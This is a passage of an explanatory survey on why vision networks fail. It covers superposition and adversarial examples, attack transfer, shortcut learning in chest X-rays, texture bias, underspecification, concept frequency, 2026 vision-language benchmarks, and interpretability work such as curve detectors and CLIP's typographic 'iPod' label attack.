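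The attacks that a standard iterative search found in the trained networks closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The close match is not very surprising, because the search follows the slopes of the loss, and in a linear network the formula contains exactly the slopes of the gap between two classes. The formula would also hold in a linear network without overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

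The experiments that varied the number of classes and dimensions provide stronger evidence. This table gives robust accuracy for a perturbation budget of 0.2:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

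Each step to the right also adds classes, which makes the task harder for any classifier because the largest totals lie closer together. But this can't explain most of the decline, because networks with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2 percent accuracy, while networks with only eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1 percent.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other. The researchers found no adversarial examples for this network in 1,000 attempts, because any change that altered its answer also altered the correct class.

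In this artificial setting, all three grades of understanding are available because the direction of every feature is known. Overlap between features explains the failures. The formula gives how far an attack of a given size can shift the gap between two classes, so anyone with the weights can calculate, without running a search, which inputs such an attack could cause the network to misclassify. Adding dimensions prevents the failures.

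### Why an attack on one network fools another

The best attack depends on the overlaps between directions, not on which neurons carry them. Rotating all the directions in a network together would change how every neuron behaves, but it would leave the overlaps and the best attack the same. Two networks with very different activations can therefore have the same weakness.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer on 45 pairs of networks. Each network represented seven classes in only two dimensions, and the two networks in a pair started training from different random weights. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, each network arranged the classes in its own order around a circle, and attacks transferred only 5 percent of the time. When the evidence for the classes was correlated in pairs, attacks transferred 33 percent of the time. When the classes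 formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98 percent of the time.

The proposed reason is that training prevents interference between features that often occur together. Strong correlations in the data leave few good ways to arrange the features, so separately trained networks end up with similar arrangements.

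Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by proposing that networks learn similar faint patterns. The 5 percent result is relevant to this explanation because the networks in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment had all learned the same seven classes from the same kind of data, yet attacks hardly ever transferred unless the overlaps matched too. The result also suggests that the non-transferring attacks Preetum Nakkiran constructed might exploit overlaps peculiar to one network.

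The arrangement of classes is not always so consistent in image networks. Stevinson and colleagues took a network pretrained on millions of photographs, added a narrow layer and retrained it on CIFAR-10. It classified nearly every test image correctly, but the order of the classes was random and differed between runs. The theory implies that attacks using these class directions should transfer poorly between such networks. If they transferred well, the shared weakness would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in earlier layers.

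### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, on four collections of photographs. To control how tightly the network had to pack the classes, they inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, in line with the overlaps between the class directions.

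To measure this effect, they compared how much each attack changed the class scores with the changes predicted from the overlaps, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Some of this correlation follows from the design. When a layer has only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack that moves two of the scores has little freedom in how it moves the other eight. The correlation also only covers which scores will move during a successful attack, so it can't be used to predict which photographs an attack will succeed on.

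The accuracy figures support the theory less well. As the CIFAR-10 bottleneck widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack with a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent, so the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from about 20 to about 15 percent.

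Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. But removing most of the overlap between classes hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that this overlap is the main cause. The networks may have been so fragile at this attack budget that a modest improvement would not show, which a test with a smaller budget could check. The features that matter most may also overlap in earlier layers, which the bottleneck did not widen.

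Networks can represent classes with overlapping features even when they have enough dimensions to keep the classes separate. In vision transformers without a bottleneck, the final layer had 384 dimensions for ten classes. When the researchers increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, the number of directions that accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the class overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore produce the pattern unintentionally. However, the overlaps explained little about the attacks at the weight decay used in the bottleneck experiments, where the correlation was only 0.14.

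### Indirect measurements in larger networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in the earlier layers of an image network, so nobody can measure their overlaps directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. They reasoned that an autoencoder should do worse at this when the network packs its features more tightly.

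Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a common image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. The more robust the version, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with the same number of active features. The superposition theory implies this result, and they could think of no other change that would have the same effect. Shi and colleagues object that the measure has untested confounds. For example, activations that vary in fewer directions should be easier to reconstruct, even if the features within those directions overlap just as much.

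Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images altered by an iterative attack. This fits the idea that an attack nudges many features at once. However, the one-step attack raised the average only to 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to describe any unusual input.

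Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features from the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each feature:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. A network must share neurons among features when F is larger than the number of neurons.

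Adversarial training does not always reduce F, as it should if vulnerability came from superposition alone. F roughly doubled in some networks trained to distinguish two classes and fell by up to 60 percent in some trained to distinguish ten. Networks with very few neurons lost features on every task, while the widest single-layer networks gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers and increased it in the later ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and forces it to discard features when it doesn't.

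These results are evidence against the rule that robust networks always have less superposition. They don't rule out a causal role for interference, because a network can gain features without any overlap as long as F stays below the number of neurons. They may not contradict the ResNet18 evidence either. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a demanding task for a network of that size, and on Bereska and colleagues' account, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in such a case. But both groups rely on autoencoders to find the features, so neither has measured the overlaps directly.

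### Overlap and non-robust features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), by an independent researcher, tries to connect superposition with the non-robust features theory. It repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment and also found that adversarial training reduces superposition, over a range of feature rarity that excluded the extremes, where the effect is inconsistent. It then used data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

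On this account, adversarial training removes the fragile features, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store. Lower superposition would then be a result of adversarial training and might not be what makes the network robust. This weakens the inference from the robust ResNet18 networks, where nobody changed superposition independently.

The outcome follows almost directly from the design, though. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and allowed attacks a tenth as large as the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can erase or fake about 20 of them at once. Leaving out a weak feature also adds very little to the network's squared error, at most 0.04. Under these conditions, any sensible training method would drop the weak features.

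Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate those in Ilyas and colleagues' theory, and that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between strong and weak features. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the retained ones, but rescaled the directions before measuring the overlaps. The dropped features' directions had been less than 0.01 long, so those directions may be little more than remnants of training.

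The two theories disagree about what an attack adds to an image. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an image altered towards "cat" contains a real but faint sign of a cat. If interference is the whole explanation, the image instead contains traces of many unrelated features that the network misclassifies as a cat. Networks trained on mislabelled, attacked images learned to recognise real cats, which supports the first theory. Gorton and Lewis respond that the attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Their explanation probably requires the newly trained network's features to overlap in a similar way to the original network's, so that the combination and a real cat produce similar activations.

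For some patterns, superposition could provide the internal mechanism that the non-robust features theory lacks. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it interferes with them. Interference could also help explain why static can produce a confident answer, and hence why perceptual manifolds are so large. But a faint pattern is fragile even when it has a dimension to itself, because an attacker can remove it directly. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled a simple linear classifier, which had no hidden layer where features would have to share dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

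Researchers still do not know how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary image networks to attack. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so its class directions have to overlap. If the network spread them evenly, each pair would overlap by only about 0.03, and the overlaps would increase the worst effect of a change of fixed length by a factor of √(1000/512), or 1.4. That is too little to explain why networks lose nearly all their accuracy to changes that people can barely see. A real network may arrange its classes less evenly, but if superposition is the main cause, most of the harmful overlap is probably in earlier layers. In those layers, researchers do not know the full set of features or their directions, so they cannot use the formula to calculate an attack in advance. They also cannot change the amount of superposition without changing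 the rest of the network, so they cannot run the test that would show how much of the vulnerability it causes.

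## Edge cases, shortcuts and changed conditions

Vision networks also misread images that nobody has altered, and most people who rely on these networks will never face an attack. Engineers often call all such failures edge cases, but they have different causes, and fixing one kind can make another worse.

### What people mean by an edge case

An edge case may be a rare object or combination, such as an overturned lorry, or an ordinary object under changed conditions, such as snowfall, a new camera or a different hospital. Sometimes neither the object nor the conditions are unusual, but a shortcut has stopped working. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the snow that the National Academies committee's classifier used to recognise bears. That classifier would probably label a bear in a summer forest as a dog, even though the scene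 is ordinary.

Developers can deal with a rare object by collecting more pictures of it, and with a new camera by collecting pictures taken with it. But if a model has learned to recognize bears by the snow around them, more pictures of bears in snow would only strengthen that shortcut. To break it, developers need pictures of bears in places without snow and pictures of dogs in snow.

Some cases fit two of these descriptions. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on visual tasks for six-year-olds, including counting the body parts of abnormal animals. When a picture showed something like a five-legged cat, the models often gave the number for a normal animal. A five-legged cat is very rare, and it also makes a shortcut fail, because a model that recognises a cat can nearly always answer "four" without counting.

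Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that the shortcut matters. When they altered familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe sports logo, models counted correctly only about 17 percent of the time. Removing the background nearly doubled accuracy. The altered objects were just as rare without their backgrounds, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. However, a plain background also makes an object easier to see.

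### How a network learned the hospital instead of the disease

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the shapes swapped corners, it labelled stars as moons. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position, which a test set from the same source as the training set could not reveal.

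Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut of this kind in medicine, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources:

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
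| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The performance measure was the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. This chance is 0.5 for a network that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For a network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together, it was 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

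Pneumonia rates differed between the two training hospitals, which gave the network an easy cue. Mount Sinai supplied about 92 percent of the training images with pneumonia but only about 20 percent of those without. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every NIH image would have scored 0.861. Networks could easily have followed such a rule, since they could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 percent of the time. One likely clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

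This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested it by selecting training images so that both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia. The network then performed about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is a good causal test because only the pneumonia rates changed.

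Part of the 0.931 came from something other than the lungs, so the fall to 0.815 does not measure how much worse the network was at reading the lungs in the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only about 40 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

Networks did not always become less accurate at a new hospital. Those trained at just one of the two large sources did about as well in Indiana as they did at the source where they were trained, but significantly worse at the other large source. Doctors who know about the shortcut can therefore expect problems when disease rates differ between the training hospitals. They still have to test how well the network performs at their own hospital, and they cannot predict from the explanation which patients it will misdiagnose.

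### Whether networks rely on texture

A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself. A network might recognise an elephant by its wrinkled skin and pay little attention to its outline. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that this is typical of CNNs, the convolutional networks that were then the standard design. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22 percent of the time.

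The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81 percent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) re-tested the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and reached the opposite conclusion. They object that a picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either. A network could recognise nearly every cat from its shape alone and still label a cat with elephant skin as "elephant". They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured the loss of accuracy. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning short contours and small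 parts, though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture.

A vision-language model's preference for shape depends partly on how the question is worded. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) raised one model's share of shape choices from 49 to 72 percent just by rewording the prompt. The *KidVis* study reports that models solving jigsaw puzzles tended to match colours and patterns without checking whether the edges fit. This is weaker evidence than the suppression experiments because it comes from examining individual answers, without a controlled comparison.

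The original finding about conflicting cues still stands, but "networks see texture, people see shape" oversimplifies it. A network that relies on local contours may still make little use of how the parts fit together, which would be a different shortcut. Predicting a particular system's failures requires measuring how much it relies on each cue, because results for ImageNet networks may not hold for a medical scanner.

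### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the X-ray study, the training data rewarded the wrong rule. Training can also leave open which of several rules a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out test images but behave differently under other conditions.

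Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with the same images and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the images. The networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about half a point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones.

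The ordinary test therefore did not help in choosing a network for blocky images. A network's result on one kind of damaged image was also often a poor guide to its result on another. The study found similar variation in networks that detect eye disease when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training set.

The tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin describe could explain this. How far a boundary tilts in a direction where the training images hardly vary may be a matter of chance, and new conditions, such as a camera with a different sensor, may shift images in that same direction.

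Underspecification complicates repairs because retraining a network to correct one fault may also change, by chance, how it behaves in conditions nobody tests. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by testing several retrained networks under many conditions and keeping the best one, but only for conditions it thinks to test.

### What a tenfold rarer concept costs

Rare objects are a problem even when a network has learned no misleading rule. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how frequency affects accuracy in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or vehicle, appeared in five large collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

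accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training images that contain the concept, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. Since log₁₀(n/10) = log₁₀(n) − 1, accuracy is b percentage points lower when a concept is ten times rarer, whether its count falls from a million to 100,000 or from 1,000 to 100. The rule can hold only over a middle range, because accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

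Suppose b is 10, and a model recognises a concept with 10,000 training images 70 percent of the time. It will recognise a concept with 1,000 images 60 percent of the time and one with 100 images 50 percent of the time. To bring the rarest concept up to 70 percent, developers would need another 9,900 images of it. They could collect these for one known concept, but not for thousands of concepts that nobody has listed. If they instead gathered more images from the web at random, the whole collection would have to grow a hundredfold, for instance from 400 million images to 40 billion.

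Later studies mostly support the link between frequency and accuracy but differ on how strict it is. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, coped with uneven data notably better than classifiers trained on fixed labels. The training method can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy on rare categories, though it doesn't eliminate it.

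Rare combinations of objects are a harder problem than rare objects, because there are far more of them. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of objects that never occurred together in its training data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object occurred separately. This is somewhat encouraging, because if it holds generally, a model that has seen many cows and many beaches should cope with a cow on a beach.

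Qu and Xie (2025) found in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* that combinations do matter. They compared how often two concepts appeared together with how often they would do so by chance. If "cow" occurs in one caption in 1,000 and "beach" in one in 100, both would appear by chance in one caption in 100,000. If they appear together in only one in a million, the pair is ten times rarer than chance would predict. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5 percent of images with the least associated concepts than on the 5 percent with the most associated ones. Accuracy also fell when they edited unusual pairs into photographs. The two studies used different tasks (finding a picture that matches a description and naming an object), so both results may be right. A model can learn "cow" and "beach" as separate concepts and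 still be less accurate on a cow on a beach because it partly relies on grass to recognise cows.

The frequency rule is one of the better predictive tools for edge cases, because developers can apply it before a model fails. They can use it to predict average accuracy for a concept and decide where to collect data. But it does not predict which photographs of a rare vehicle the model will misread.

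### What current models still misread

Tests of vision-language models offer some evidence of the extent to which better training has reduced these failures. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 picture puzzles that need almost no knowledge or language, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent in January 2026, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent. On a 20-puzzle version, the same model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds from one school.

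The scores varied a lot by task. Gemini followed tangled lines correctly 83 percent of the time, while several other models never did. But when Gemini had to count stacked blocks, some of them hidden, it was right only 20.5 percent of the time, while the adults made no mistakes. In one puzzle, lines led from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core with each other's bins.

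Chen and colleagues suggest that models fail because they turn shapes into words and then reason about the words. A person compares two outlines directly, but a model might describe both as "compact with a bump on the right" and miss the difference between them. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this explanation, but it is not a reliable record of how they reached their answers.

By November 2026, scores had risen a good deal, and some of the rise came from a surprisingly simple change. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, resized each picture according to how much fine detail it contained, without retraining the models. They also let the models enlarge parts of a picture while keeping the whole picture in view. These are the BabyVision scores, in percent:

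| Model | Unaided | With resizing | With resizing and enlarged details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.1 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2 | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5 | 60.1 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 48.5 | 59.4 |

Resizing adds no information about the scene, so the models must have been losing information that was already in the picture. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and converts them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that its language part can process. If each token covers 32 pixels and a pattern has a stripe every 8 pixels, four stripes fall within one token. Doubling the picture's width and height leaves two stripes per token but requires four times as many tokens. In the Qwen model, patterns with eight stripes per token kept less than half their strength in the final tokens.

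Zhan and colleagues found that the language part of the Qwen model also failed to retrieve counts that were still present in the tokens. They showed the model strips with 6 to 20 objects spread over ten token positions. With fewer than one object per token, the model counted correctly at least 93 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 27 percent at one object per token and to zero above that. Yet a simple linear classifier trained on the same tokens recovered the right number every time. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it had been trained on such strips and had to choose among only seven numbers.

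The number of objects per token also predicts which of these strips the model will miscount. But crowded tokens are evidently not the main reason these models miscount objects in ordinary photographs. On CountQA, a test of counting objects in everyday scenes, resizing slightly lowered the scores of Kimi K3 and Qwen and slightly raised those of the other two models.

The resizing results also help explain the errors on the five-legged cat. On Vo and colleagues' altered objects, resizing raised Qwen's score from 62 to 75 percent but Kimi K3's only from 46 to 49. Qwen seems to have missed some of the extra legs and stripes because it couldn't see them well enough. Kimi K3's errors more plausibly come from a strong expectation about the right number, though other visual problems could also cause them.

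Newer models count much better than older ones, but crowded pictures remain difficult. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.5 percent on CountQA and the later GPT-6 Sol scored 73.0 percent. On FSC-147, whose pictures often contain dozens of similar objects, GPT-6 Sol scored only 38.7 percent.

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, made the broadest comparison, testing GPT-6 Astra and five rivals on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. They describe recognition and counting as shared strengths of current models and spatial reasoning as less uniform. Their scores give a somewhat different impression:

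| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Five rivals | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising things | 77.0 | 69.6 to 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6 to 80.3 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3 to 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across several views | 89.6 | 66.8 to 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Locating a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 48.1 to 63.1 | 95.0 |
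| Answering questions about driving scenes | 80.8 | 71.2 to 77.1 | 88.1 |

The models score similarly on recognition, but all are more than 20 points behind people. Astra is the only one that matches people in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues deliberately favoured benchmarks on which current models still do poorly, so the recognition gap does not mean that Astra misreads a quarter of everyday photographs.

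Precise measurement in three dimensions is also a weakness. Astra's error was about 1.4 times that of a specialist model in estimating depth, and about 2.3 times in reconstructing a scene from several views. On microscope images of tissue, it scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a specialist model and 82.0 for people. Models could often find the cell nuclei but not name their type, especially when the type was uncommon. This fits the frequency rule, but the differences between cell types are also subtle, and the study did not measure how often such images occurred in training.

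Larger models don't reliably do better on visual tests. On the *KidVis* tests, three children averaged 95 percent and GPT-5 averaged 67 percent. The Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 8 billion, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at each step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The rise in BabyVision scores during 2026 shows that these weaknesses are not permanent, whatever combination of size, training and image preparation produced the improvement.

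### Whether natural and adversarial failures share a cause

At a general level, these failures share a cause. Training rewards any cue that lowers the loss, so a network may learn a hospital's marker on an X-ray as readily as the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues therefore treat adversarial vulnerability as one result of shortcut learning. But this explanation is so broad that it would fit almost any error.

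Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make a more precise connection in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of a picture, and that the network misreads a share μ of the noisy copies. A theorem about bell-curve noise then implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance

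d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an image the network misreads. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 1 percent becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, d is 0.23. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise itself has a typical length of about 39. An attacker can therefore find an error with a change less than one-hundredth the size of the noise. Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to one in a million would only double the distance.

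On this account, successful attacks on a network that makes occasional errors in noise need no special explanation. Ford and colleagues also found that methods that improved resistance to attacks tended to improve accuracy in noise, and vice versa. But the argument concerns random noise on each pixel, which is a very different sort of change from an overturned lorry or a new hospital.

Remedies for adversarial failures mostly don't help with natural ones, or the reverse, which suggests that the two have different main causes. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks better on noisy and blurred images but worse in fog and low contrast. Their explanation is that the training teaches networks to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

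Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, rarely carried over to natural ones, such as photographs collected later or taken from videos. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on misleading backgrounds. If the background is a strong, stable signal, an attacker can't easily erase it, so training against attacks can lead the network to use it.

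Recent results for vision-language models support the same conclusion, though they come from different models. With both of Zhan and colleagues' aids, Kimi K3 scored 58 percent on BabyVision at low reasoning effort and 81 percent at the highest. A model that reasons for longer can recheck a line it followed badly, but longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 from altered images.

On balance, the evidence suggests that these failures partly share an origin but mostly need separate remedies. Errors caused by random noise are closely related to adversarial errors, while failures caused by rare cases, a change of hospital or misleading backgrounds depend mostly on what the training data contained. Developers can't assume that a network that resists attacks will cope with fog, or that one trained on billions of varied photographs will resist an attacker.

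## How much of a vision network researchers can read

Most of the explanations so far come from experiments on a network's training data, inputs or answers. Some researchers instead try to read the network itself, by working out what its neurons and layers compute. This could help predict failures, because an engineer who knew which internal steps lead a network to answer "stop sign" could look for scenes that disrupt them. The methods have explained a good deal about how networks handle ordinary pictures, but they have helped researchers predict or repair few failures.

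### Feature visualisation

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to sort a large collection of photographs by how strongly they activate it and look at the top ones. Feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) popularised in an article of that name, creates a new picture instead. The computer starts from random static and repeatedly adjusts the pixels:

x ← x + α · ∇ₓa(x)

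Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, and α is the step size. This is essentially an adversarial attack with a neuron's activation in place of the loss, and without constraints it tends to produce the same meaningless speckle. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as requiring the image to still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations. The resulting images can show recognisable fur, wheels or eyes, but they depend partly on the constraints.

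Ordinary photographs explain a network's responses better than feature visualisations do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two photographs would activate part of a network more strongly. People were right 82 percent of the time after studying visualisations and 92 percent after studying photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The visualisations helped explain how the network responds to normal pictures, but they did not explain why it misidentifies any of them.

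### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that researchers could understand a network as a collection of circuits, which are groups of neurons and the weights connecting them. They studied InceptionV1, an image network that Google released in 2014. In one layer of 480 neurons, about ten respond to curves, each to curves at a different angle.

Cammarata and colleagues tested this interpretation by drawing artificial curves, rotating them and measuring the activations. Each neuron responded most strongly at one angle and more weakly as the curve turned away from it, and together the neurons covered the full circle. The weights also fit the interpretation, since a curve detector has positive weights from earlier neurons that respond to short lines along the curve and negative weights from neurons that respond to lines at conflicting angles.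 The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand according to this account, and its neurons responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

This is probably the most complete explanation of any part of a vision network, because the rebuilt neurons would have failed if the account had been badly wrong. But it explains something the network does correctly. *Zoom In* also describes a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An overturned car should activate this neuron less, and engineers want predictions like this for edge cases. Whether the network would misread the car depends on many other neurons, some of which are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

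### Misleading pictures and larger networks

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations can be completely misleading about what a neuron does. They gave a network a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. The network behaves as before on photographs, but during visualisation a different unit takes over and steers the process towards a picture the researchers chose in advance.

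Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a deliberate trick, so they also examined networks that nobody had manipulated. Visualisations and photographs produced very different activations in most layers of these networks too. They also proved that visualisation can reliably reveal a neuron's behaviour only under strong assumptions about the network. The evidence for the curve detectors holds up quite well against this criticism because it also includes photographs, artificial drawings and weights.

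Two studies suggest that better networks are no easier to read, although researchers had also hoped they would be. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 human judgements about units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced human judgements with an automatic score and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. However, both studies looked at units one at a time, and a network may be easier to read using directions that span many neurons.

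### A prediction made from the inside

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, provides the best candidate for a failure that researchers predicted by looking inside a network. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs.

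If a neuron responds in the same way to an object and to its name, later layers can't use that neuron to tell them apart. Writing on an object should therefore make the network more likely to identify it as the thing the writing names. Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. The label changed CLIP's answer from "Granny Smith", at about 86 percent, to "iPod", at 99.7 percent. Dollar signs pasted over a photograph of a poodle made CLIP label it "piggy bank". In a larger test, text covering at most about a tenth of each picture changed the answer to the attacker's choice more than 90 percent of the time for some words, but less than half the time for others.

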